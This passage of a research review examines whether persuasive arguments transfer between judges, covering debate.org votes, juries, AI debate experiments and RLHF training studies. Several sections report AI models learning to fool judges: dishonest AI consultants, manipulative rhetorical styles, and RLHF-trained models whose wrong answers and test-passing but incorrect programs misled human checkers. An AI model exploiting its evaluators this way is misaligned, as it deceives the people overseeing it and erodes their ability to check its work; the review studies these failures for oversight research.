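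People share some standards. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 participants on average rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones next and appeals to authority lowest. But the inconsistent arguments make little sense on a careful reading, so ranking them second may be a shared error. Letting beliefs about a claim influence the rating can be reasonable, since a person with good reason to doubt the claim also has some reason to doubt an argument for it.

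### Votes on a debating website

The website debate.org let two users argue in writing and other users vote on who did better. Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 of these debates, with 198,759 votes, for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2019). For debates between a conservative and a liberal, they tried to predict how each conservative or liberal voter would vote. The table shows the results for debates about politics.

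| Information used for the prediction | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Which side wins more often | 50.9% |
| Features of the debaters' language | 59.6% |
| Which debater shares the voter's ideology | 80.4% |
| Ideology and language together | 81.8% |

Durmus and Cardie also report an upper limit on the accuracy of any program that sees only a debate's text. Such a program must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so even if it always predicted the majority's choice, it would match only 75.35% of the votes. When two or three people vote by tossing coins, 75% of the votes also match the majority on average (counting either side as the majority in a tie). The whole collection has about three votes per debate. If the political debates have a similar number, their voters agreed on the winner hardly more often than chance would predict.

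That is what one would expect if voters sided with their ideology 80% of the time. Two voters with the same ideology would then agree 68% of the time, and two with opposing ideologies 32%, assuming nothing else linked their votes. In an evenly divided audience, pairs of voters would agree 50% of the time on average.

Most of this disagreement may have existed before anyone read the debate. A liberal who already agreed with the liberal debater could vote for that debater without being persuaded. Durmus and Cardie's analysis of religious ideology avoids this problem by including only voters who changed their position. In debates about religion between, for example, an atheist and a Christian, predicting from the voter's own religious ideology which debater had convinced them was right 65.4% of the time, while always guessing the more successful side was right 56.1% of the time. The smaller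 advantage suggests that shared ideology affects verdicts more than persuasion, though the two analyses also differ in topic. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have responded to the person instead of the argument.

### Separating general appeal from partisan appeal

When each person judges many arguments and many people judge each argument, researchers can estimate how much of an argument's appeal is general. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, did this with a method from educational testing. In the simpler version, the probability that argument j persuades person i is

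p = σ(αᵢ − βⱼ)

where α describes the person, β is how hard the argument is for anyone to accept, and σ converts the result into a probability. People can differ in how easily they are persuaded, as Ana and Ben did, but they all rank the arguments in the same order. The fuller version adds φ, the argument's polarity:

p = σ(αᵢφⱼ − βⱼ)

Now α is the person's position on a scale that might run from conservative to liberal. An argument with φ = 1 and β = 0 has an 88% chance of persuading someone at +2 and a 12% chance of persuading someone at −2. An argument with φ = 0 and β = −1 has a 73% chance of persuading each of them.

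Kornilova and colleagues applied the fuller version to 6,320 debates from debate.org and 1,131 frequent voters. It predicted 62.6% of verdicts correctly, and 60.4% without β, so some arguments do have general appeal. They didn't test the debate model without φ, but the estimated positions clearly separated liberals from conservatives, even though the model had no data on the voters' politics. The features that made an argument divisive mostly differed from those that made it popular or unpopular with everyone.

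The same pattern appeared in about two million responses to campaign emails asking people to contact their representatives or take similar action. The model was 78.1% accurate with β and 75.0% accurate without it. These results concern actions and not just opinions, but organisations choose whom to email, so the recipients may have more in common than a random group.

### Personality and style of argument

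People differ in personality as well as politics. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, gave personality tests to 637 online workers and recorded their positions on issues such as gun control and the death penalty. Participants then read a factual exchange from an internet forum, an emotional exchange or a balanced summary by professional writers, and stated their position again.

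Personality affected which of the two kinds of forum exchange changed people's opinions more. Conscientious people, for example, responded more to emotional exchanges. But the balanced summaries changed opinions most for every personality type, so someone choosing among the three would have had no reason to tailor the choice to personality.

The balanced summaries contain arguments for both sides, so a change of opinion after reading one doesn't show which argument persuaded the reader. The personality effects also seem to have limited practical value, since Simpson and Gurevych note that Lukin and colleagues couldn't predict changes of belief very accurately.

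### Who won the debate?

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked five professional annotators to assess 51 debates, 38 between a person and an AI model and 13 between AI models. For each argument, the annotators answered questions such as whether its reasons were relevant and how convincing it was. They also named the winner or declared a draw.

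The annotators' average κ was 0.86 on the questions about arguments, which is very high, but only 0.41 on who won. The researchers used a weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses. If the 0.41 were an unweighted κ, it would mean that two annotators gave the same verdict about 62% of the time, given how often they chose each side or a draw.

A detailed rubric, revised after a trial round, probably helped the annotators agree about individual arguments. But it didn't specify how much each argument should count towards the result. Two judges can agree that one debater gave better evidence and the other answered more objections, yet disagree about who won. A training method that rewards only the winner therefore uses the verdict, which is less reliable than the judgements about individual arguments.

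In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B compete in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The AI's win rate was 51.2%, which must be a share of individual votes, because a share of 100 debates would be a whole percentage. If all 500 votes counted, the AI received 256.

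Almost any level of agreement could produce that total. The raters could have been unanimous in 99 debates, 51 for the AI and 48 for the human, with one vote for the AI in the remaining debate. Or they could have split 3–2 in every debate, with the AI winning 56. One rater would almost always be enough in the first case, but in the second, replacing that rater with another would often change the result.

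The AI generally scored higher than humans for presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and convincingness. Raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether human or AI. This suggests that an overseer can learn something about persuasion from a verdict, though raters may have adjusted their opinions to fit verdicts they had already reached.

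Panels in competitive debate usually settle disagreements by majority vote. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) used this rule when three experienced judges of Chinese university debates independently assessed contests involving AI. Under this rule, a 2–1 decision counts the same as a 3–0. It would be easy to publish the number of split decisions, and readers could use it to calculate how often two judges agree on average. If three judges must each pick a winner and are unanimous in 60% of debates, two of them agree on average 73% of the time. If they decided by tossing coins, they would be unanimous in 25% of debates.

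Comparing people with an AI judge gives only a rough idea of how much they agree with each other. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), three students each judged 50 debates between a smaller and a larger version of the same model. They agreed with GPT-4's verdict in 43, 41 and 38 debates. If they all saw the same debates and picked a winner each time, the two students closest to GPT-4 could have agreed with each other in as few as 34 debates or as many as 48. These figures also aren't corrected for chance. If the larger model usually won, a student could often have matched GPT-4 by always choosing the larger model.

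### Trial judges and juries

Court cases have higher stakes than rating tasks, and the people deciding them hear far more evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided cases tried by juries. The table summarises 3,576 criminal trials. It counts half of the hung juries, which couldn't reach a verdict, as acquittals and half as convictions.

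| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge would acquit | 14% | 3% |
| Trial judge would convict | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials. Because both usually favoured conviction, chance alone would have produced 61% agreement, so κ is about 0.43.

In most of the disagreements, the trial judge favoured conviction and the jury acquitted. A difference in the standard of proof could explain much of this. Suppose that judges and juries ranked all the trials identically by strength of evidence, but juries required stronger evidence to convict. Given their actual conviction rates, 83% for judges and 67% for juries, they would disagree in 16% of trials. They actually disagreed in 22%, so a difference in standards can't explain the remaining 6 percentage points.

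In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the study with more than 300 trials and found about the same rate of agreement. Judges were more inclined than juries to convict when the evidence was moderately strong. The complexity of the evidence or the law explained little of the disagreement. The researchers concluded that judges require less evidence than juries to convict.

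A jury reaches its verdict as a group after discussion, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether individual jurors found the same case convincing. Kalven and Zeisel also reconstructed the first ballots of 225 juries. Only 69 of them (31%) were unanimous on that ballot, although about 95% of juries in the main study eventually reached a verdict. When the first ballot produced a majority, that side won roughly nine times in ten. Final unanimity therefore exaggerates how far jurors agreed before deliberation. Researchers have also proposed deliberation as a way to decide AI debates.

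Still, 31% of first ballots were unanimous, which is far more than chance would produce. If each juror had voted to convict with a probability of 67% regardless of the evidence, fewer than 1% would have been. Jurors evidently respond to many of the same things in a trial, even allowing for any discussion before they voted. But the evidence in some trials is overwhelming, and agreement in those trials doesn't show that jurors would agree about close cases, which two skilled AI debaters would tend to produce.

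### Telling lasting differences from noise

Disagreement has the opposite problem, because it can come from carelessness, tiredness or a mood that changes by the next day. The theory section's model can include this as a fourth part of a judge's response, e, which varies randomly each time. Two judges who rate the same arguments then have a correlation of

(var t + var b) / (var t + var b + var x + var e)

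If one judge rates the same arguments twice, the two sets of ratings share x as well, so their correlation is

(var t + var b + var x) / (var t + var b + var x + var e)

Dividing the correlation between two judges' ratings by the correlation between each judge's own repeated ratings removes the noise and gives the original measure of transfer. Suppose two judges' ratings correlate at 0.4. If each judge's repeated ratings correlate at 0.45, transfer is 0.89, and the judges differ mostly because both are inconsistent. If the repeated ratings correlate at 0.9, transfer is only 0.44, and a system could learn to exploit the lasting differences between the judges.

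Collections of argument ratings usually contain only one verdict per person on each case, so they can't supply the second correlation, between a person's repeated verdicts on the same case. People asked to judge a case again may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are and make transfer between judges look too low.

De Wynter and Yuan offer a partial substitute by comparing each annotator's verdict with the scores that annotator gave. In 27% of cases, annotators did not pick the debater whose arguments they had scored higher in total. Some of these mismatches may be noise, but others may be reasonable, because one decisive argument can outweigh several decent ones.

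Another approach is to check whether a person's disagreements are predictable. Kornilova and colleagues estimated voters' positions from some debates and used them to predict the same people's votes on others. That would be impossible if all the disagreement were noise, so some of it must be lasting. But their model was wrong about 37% of the votes, which could reflect noise or personal tastes that a single number for each voter can't capture.

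## AI debate experiments with human judges

People often disagree about the same argument, and records of their verdicts rarely show who was right. Experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can check both whether an argument persuades several judges and whether it supports the correct answer. Researchers designed most of these experiments to test whether debate helps people find the truth, and the evidence about differences between judges is largely a by-product.

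### Stories that the judge cannot read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested debate on difficult questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. Each defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 were on New York University's debate team.

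Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason debate had no clear advantage with GPT-4 is that the model defended wrong answers badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant, compared with 60% when a person was.

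Some judges did better than others, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they decided. The team also fitted a statistical model of how much judges' skill varies. The table shows the accuracy this model implies for a fairly weak judge (one standard deviation below average) and a fairly strong one (one above).

| Format | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 90% |
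| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 86% |
| Debate between AI systems | 60% | 90% |
| Consultancy with an AI system | 52% | 97% |

The choice of judge seems to have mattered least in debates between people, but the estimates are rough because each format had only about 75 to 155 verdicts. The differences between judges are also differences in skill, which aren't evidence that an argument persuades some judges and not others.

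Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some questions. In debates between people, verdicts varied about as much within a question as across all questions. If certain wrong answers had fooled everybody, debates on the same question would have tended to end the same way. The variation suggests that few wrong answers fool every judge however the debaters argue, though fewer than 50 questions had a second debate. Because each debate produced its own transcript, the result can't show whether one particular argument would fool every judge.

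### Arguments chosen by an AI judge and shown to people

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question but had AI systems do all the debating. At each turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate statements, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers then showed the debates to people, which tested whether arguments chosen to persuade an AI judge also persuade humans. In the final round, 21 people gave 953 verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of people and of the AI judge.

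| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debates made of statements picked by an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, still led people to the truth. This is little evidence that the statements that persuaded the AI judge also persuaded people, because GPT-4-Turbo picked statements for both debaters. If its picks made both sides more persuasive by the same amount, the effects on the verdict would cancel out.

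In consultancy only one side speaks, so no opposing statement offsets the consultant's persuasiveness. The AI judge did little better than guessing, while people were right 78% of the time. The statements that GPT-4-Turbo preferred may have been less persuasive to people, or people may just be better at this task. Telling these explanations apart would have required showing people randomly chosen statements from the same consultant on the same questions.

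Earlier rounds of the project allow a rough comparison. They ranged from debates with no selection to debates in which other models picked from four candidates. The accuracy of people who read finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, so selection by an AI judge had no obvious effect on their accuracy. But each round used different questions, and a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

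Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth more often. They held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection, and an AI judge picked the winners. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The AI judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate.

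To see whether people followed the same pattern, the team gave them debates by two weaker debaters. The tournament rated debaters as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The main debater, based on GPT-4-Turbo, was rated 141, and the weaker two, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, were rated 79 and −60. By the AI judges' ratings, GPT-4-Turbo should beat Claude 59% of the time, and Claude should beat GPT-3.5 69% of the time.

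People were less accurate when they judged debates by the weaker debaters, and they found these models less persuasive as consultants. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy in debate therefore seems to hold for people too, though the evidence comes from three debaters and different sets of questions. People's results with Claude and GPT-3.5 were very similar, whereas AI judges' results differed more between those two than between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

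Even two closely related AI judges can differ. A GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate when the basic version of GPT-4, which was not trained to follow instructions, picked the statements in place of GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers attribute this to the two models ranking the same statements differently. But the basic version also strongly favoured answers in a certain position, so it may have been bad at picking statements.

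In a later discussion, a member of the team said that when they gave GPT-4 the human debates and consultancies from the 2023 experiment, it agreed with the human judges much more often about debates than about consultancies. The team member gave no figures. Some of this difference would appear even if GPT-4 and the human judges had nothing in common except their accuracy. The human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If GPT-4 was equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to theirs, they would agree in 73% of debates but only 62% of consultancies. A format that makes judges more accurate should therefore increase agreement, whether or not it makes them respond to the same arguments.

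### Where the mistakes came from

Several features of these experiments probably made the judges more alike than judges elsewhere. The stories were fictional and unfamiliar, so nobody had background knowledge or strong opinions about them. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Quotations also gave every judge solid evidence. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

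Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, partly based on how well each agreed with the others. They reasonably wanted to avoid using the correct answers to pick judges. But this procedure tends to remove people who respond to arguments in unusual ways, and their responses would show whether some arguments persuade only certain judges.

Among the judges who remained, accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. The difference came from consultancies in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. Judges may differ in how well they resist a dishonest consultant, but chance would produce much of the same pattern, because each judge heard about 22 debates and only about 11 dishonest consultants. If every judge had an 88% chance of being right in a debate and a 65% chance against a dishonest consultant, their scores would have a standard deviation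 of about 7 percentage points in debate and about 14 against dishonest consultants.

In both projects, the researchers read every debate that ended in the wrong verdict and recorded what contributed to the mistake. Their notes give more information about which mistakes other judges would have made. The table shows the main causes as shares of the wrong verdicts. A verdict can have several causes.

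| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The judge missed something important | 38% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |

If the honest debater never quotes the decisive passage, another judge is likely to make the same mistake because both judges, like Dietrich and List's jurors, share the same evidence. Overlooking a clear argument is a mistake more particular to the individual judge, and a second judge might well notice the argument. Other judges may or may not share a false intuition. With AI debaters, most mistakes involved a weakness in the transcript, so improving the honest debater would probably have corrected more of them than replacing the judge.

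### Judges with opposing beliefs

Debates about fictional stories leave out prior beliefs, which strongly affected the votes at debate.org. Rahman and colleagues included them by using factual claims about COVID-19. From a survey of 650 people, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about matters such as vaccines and masks and half with sceptical views. Each judge said whether a claim was true, took part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, covering 121 claims. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

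| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points over their own earlier answers. The study reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, but this is in comparison with consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

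The final version of the study also covers climate change. Across both topics, Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

In the COVID-19 debates, a judge's beliefs made no detectable difference to accuracy after the researchers controlled for the judge's experience with AI and where they lived. A mainstream judge's odds of being right were 1.10 times a sceptical judge's, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptical judges are right 69% of the time, mainstream judges could be right between about 61% and 79% of the time. The difference in accuracy between the groups may therefore have been as large as the improvement from debate in either group.

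Persuasion is easier to see in the consultancies because each had only one advocate. The next table shows how often the judge switched to the consultant's side in sessions where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer.

| Judges | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 78% of 40 sessions | 61% of 76 sessions |
| Sceptical | 72% of 43 sessions | 39% of 64 sessions |

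Consultants who were right persuaded the two groups about equally often, but those who were wrong persuaded mainstream judges much more often than sceptical ones. If mainstream judges were just easier to persuade, as Ana was compared with Ben, they should have switched more often in both columns by a similar amount. The false arguments may therefore have suited one group better than the other. But the 21-point gap is one of several that could have stood out, and each judge contributed several sessions. The two groups may also have started out right about different claims, and so heard different false arguments.

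These results don't show whether the same transcript convinced both groups. Judges questioned the debaters during each session, so every session produced a different transcript. There were also fewer than four debates per claim on average, and fewer than two in each group. The groups' similar accuracy doesn't settle the question either. If each group is right about 70% of the claims, the share that both get right could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

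Rahman and colleagues compared people with an AI judge by giving GPT-4o each claim that a person had judged, in the same format. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person in 67.9% of debates but in only 52.2% of consultancies. In debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, so they would have agreed about 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The 10 points of extra agreement imply that both were wrong in about 14% of debates, which is nearly half of the debates that people got wrong. Unrelated errors would have made both wrong in only 9%. People may share more errors with each other than with a language model, but they may also share fewer, because the people in this study came from two groups with opposing beliefs.

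In consultancy, GPT-4o and the person it was compared with agreed about as often as one would expect from two judges with no errors in common. Giving GPT-4o a description of that person, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, raised agreement to 64.7%. In debate, where agreement was 66.1%, the same description didn't improve it. This suggests that the result depends more on who is judging in consultancy than in debate. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4o didn't imitate people faithfully. With a description, it was right in more than 77% of debates, compared with 70% for the people it imitated, so it can't have reproduced all their mistakes.

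### Styles meant to exploit common biases

The debaters in these experiments tried to persuade, but nobody told them to use dishonest rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. For each of four short detective stories, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each debate had six speeches, and both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four styles, using extra length, technical language, faulty reasoning, or an early framing that later evidence was supposed to fit.

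There were 68 debates. Four were unaltered, one for each story, and in the other 64 either the truthful or the untruthful side used one of the manipulative styles. Each of 369 people judged one debate. Using a manipulative style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If an unaltered debate would have split the judges evenly, about 59 in 100 would choose the side that used a manipulative style. The truthful and untruthful sides used these styles equally often, so being right does not explain the gain.

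| Style | Shift (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early framing | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No style had a significant effect on its own, because each estimate depends on a small part of the sample. The four estimates are close together, and the experiment can't show whether one style works better than another or whether the same people fall for all four.

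Liu and colleagues screened the debates on six AI judges before showing them to people. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one AI judge changed its verdict towards the side with the manipulative style and none changed in the opposite direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version and screened that. The experiment therefore also tests whether arguments transfer from AI judges to people, and it is a cleaner test than Khan's because the screening favoured only one side of each debate. Arguments that had worked on at least one AI judge also worked on a minority of people.

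Liu and colleagues didn't show people the versions that failed, so it is unknown how much the screening contributed. Debates could pass by luck. Suppose a rewrite has no real effect, but each AI judge has a 5% chance of switching towards the rewritten side and a 5% chance of switching away from it. The rewrite would pass about 20% of the time, and after enough new versions every debate would have one that passed. If many debates passed this way, the 8.6 points would be mostly the effect of the styles themselves. If few did, the screening may have found unusually effective examples, and the same styles would persuade fewer people without it.

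After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Of those who judged an altered debate, 30% correctly named the biased side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, which would mean that judges differ in how easily such styles affect them. But people who have already rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased.

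Another result suggests a more serious shared weakness, a preference for whichever side speaks first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing, and about six in ten chose the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey's test, described in the theory section, is to reverse the speaking order and see whether the result changes. Liu and colleagues balanced the order across the four stories but kept it the same within each one, so the side that spoke first may have had the stronger-looking case in some stories. Four stories are too few to average this out.

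Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who emphasised other things, such as motive, were right 46% of the time. This could be because some judges look for better evidence than others, or because physical evidence pointed clearly to the culprit in only some of the stories.

### What a judge knows and what a judge looks up

Debate experiments usually ensure that judges can't know the answer, but in real oversight some judges will. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) revisits a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. That result seemed to show that people can catch an AI system's mistakes by questioning it.

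The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation, at least for questions that tested factual knowledge. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where participants had no knowledge of their own.

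This strategy can do well without anyone assessing an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions, and an AI system is right on 75% of the rest. Together they are right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the person alone, guessing where necessary. If a better AI system is right 95% of the time overall and never errs on a question the person can answer, together they are right 95% of the time, the same as the AI system alone.

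Whether an argument persuades a judge also depends on what that judge knows, as in the example of Concorde. A system trained on a lawyer's verdicts would learn to avoid mistakes about contracts but not about surgery. As AI systems come to know more than any of their judges, fewer of their mistakes will fall within any judge's expertise, so judges will disagree less for this reason. More of the remaining mistakes would then be ones that all the judges miss.

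In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers the same 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that such answers were correct most of the time. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly. Participants then searched the internet for evidence for about 20 minutes per question. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

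The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so neither group beat GPT-4's own 75%. After their research, they grew more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The research did help somewhat, since participants' confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

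In this experiment, GPT-4 defended the answer it actually gave and was usually right, whereas the consultants in the other experiments were wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat the more trustworthy kind of consultant, and they knew of no public experiment in which one had done so with human judges and a leading AI model. In their own smaller trial, with 192 people and an older model, participants were right 73% of the time if they first read a short argument for each side and 69% of the time if they just talked to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

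The main experiment is unusual because everyone assessed the same AI-written answers. Its statistical model separately estimated how much participants differed and how much questions differed. If an average participant would give the correct answer to a question a 70% chance, a participant one standard deviation better would give it 76%. If the question were instead one standard deviation easier, the average participant would give it 85%. Differences between questions therefore mattered more than differences between participants, as one would expect if participants mostly struggled with the same questions.

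This doesn't rule out that some arguments persuade only certain judges, because the model gives each person a single level of skill for all the questions. Two people with the same overall accuracy could believe different wrong answers, and the model would treat the difference as noise. With about 100 people for each of the 12 wrong answers, the data could show whether nearly everybody believed some of them while only certain people believed others, and whether the same people fell for the same kinds of error.

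### The missing experiment

Khan and Liu and their colleagues used AI judges to choose arguments, then showed those arguments to people. Recchia and colleagues showed the same arguments to many people but didn't choose them for their persuasiveness. None of these experiments tested whether arguments chosen because they persuaded some people also persuade others, although a system that trains on human verdicts constantly chooses arguments this way.

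An experiment of this kind could have three steps:

1. Each judge decides several dozen cases, and the researchers record which kinds of argument persuade that judge.
2. An AI system then writes 16 arguments for an assigned answer to a new question. The answer is right half the time. The researchers select the argument that they expect to persuade the judge most, and another at random.
3. The judge sees one of the two arguments. Several other judges, whose verdicts had no influence on the selection, see the same arguments.

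Suppose the selected argument beats the random one by 10 points with the judge it was meant for. If it also beats it by 10 points with the other judges, the persuasive effect has transferred completely. If their gain is 5 points, half the effect was specific to the first judge. The second step needs new questions because an argument may have won a judge's vote partly by luck, and counting that vote again would make the judge look more unusual than they are.

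Since the researchers know the right answers, they can also compare selected arguments for true and false conclusions to estimate how many of the false ones a held-out judge would catch.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose selected arguments win 60% of the time with the intended judges, compared with 50% for random ones, and the gain with other judges is two-thirds as large, as in the theory section's first example. Detecting the difference between the two groups of judges would take about 3,400 verdicts on selected arguments from each group, and more in practice, because verdicts on the same argument are related. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human verdicts over their whole project, so an experiment on this scale is feasible.

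## Training experiments: what an AI learns when it is rewarded for convincing a fixed judge

Picking the best of 16 arguments is a mild form of selection. Training adjusts a model after every batch of verdicts, often thousands of times, so the model can develop tactics that would rarely appear among 16 ordinary attempts. Training experiments show what those tactics are and whether they help the model to be right. A few also provide some evidence on whether tactics learned on one judge work on another.

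### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

To detect judge hacking, researchers train a model on questions with known answers but reward it only for the judge's approval. They track approval and accuracy separately. If both rise, the model is learning the task, but if approval rises while accuracy stalls or falls, it is learning to convince the judge of wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judge accepts 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 50 right, and the judge still accepts 40 of those, but it now accepts 35 of the wrong answers. Approval has risen from 60% to 75%, although the model is no more accurate. The judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, has risen from 40% to 70%.

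Those figures concern only the judge that supplied the reward. Finding out whether other judges would make the same mistakes takes a held-out judge.

| Training judge's approval | Held-out judge's approval | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The model has learned the task |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | The model exploits a shared error |
| Rises | Flat | Flat or falling | The model exploits something particular to its judge |

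Most of these experiments measure accuracy and the training judge's approval but have no held-out judge. They can show that a model hacked its judge, but not which kind of weakness it exploited.

### Ratings from some people, tested on others

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, because new people saw the trained models' answers. The researchers trained models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

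The rewards came from three sources. For the questions, one reward model learned from people's verdicts in the debate project by Khan and colleagues, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, a simple rule that imitated how people check programs.

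Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to check the answers and 10 students to check the programs. The checkers had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Checkers who made more errors |
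|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts from the debate project | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while accuracy hardly changed. The checkers didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes per answer before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its mistakes misled people far less often.

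On the questions, the checkers were held-out judges, because the reward models had been trained on other people's ratings. The wrong answers became more convincing to them too, which points to shared errors. Most of the checkers got worse, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The minority who didn't get worse may have been harder to fool, but with so many checkers and so few verdicts from each, some would have shown no decline just by chance.

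Time pressure may be one of the weaknesses they shared. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most adults need about 15 minutes to read. Nobody could read a whole passage in three minutes, so a model's selective quotes or invented evidence had a good chance of going unnoticed, whichever judge was checking.

This is strong evidence that persuasion learned from one group can work on another, but it isn't a test of training on a single person. Each reward model pooled many people's ratings, so individual quirks would largely have cancelled out. The original raters also didn't judge the trained models' answers, so nobody can calculate what share of the persuasive effect carried over to the new group.

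The separation was less complete for programming. In a pilot study, the researchers found that their own student subjects typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and they designed the reward to imitate that habit. The trained model then produced wrong programs that passed the simple tests and were harder to read, which made the students rely on tests even more.

In the programming data, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. In the theory section's model, squaring the second figure gives the share of a judge's response that comes from soundness, about 24%. Everything two judges have in common makes up 63%, so weaknesses they share account for about 39%, and the remaining 37% of the response is individual peculiarities and noise. This split is rough and probably exaggerates the shared weaknesses,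 because programs were counted as either right or wrong, while people may have responded to how nearly right they were. Still, it fits the training result that a model could gain a good deal of approval from both students at once without writing better programs.

### A disputed set-up

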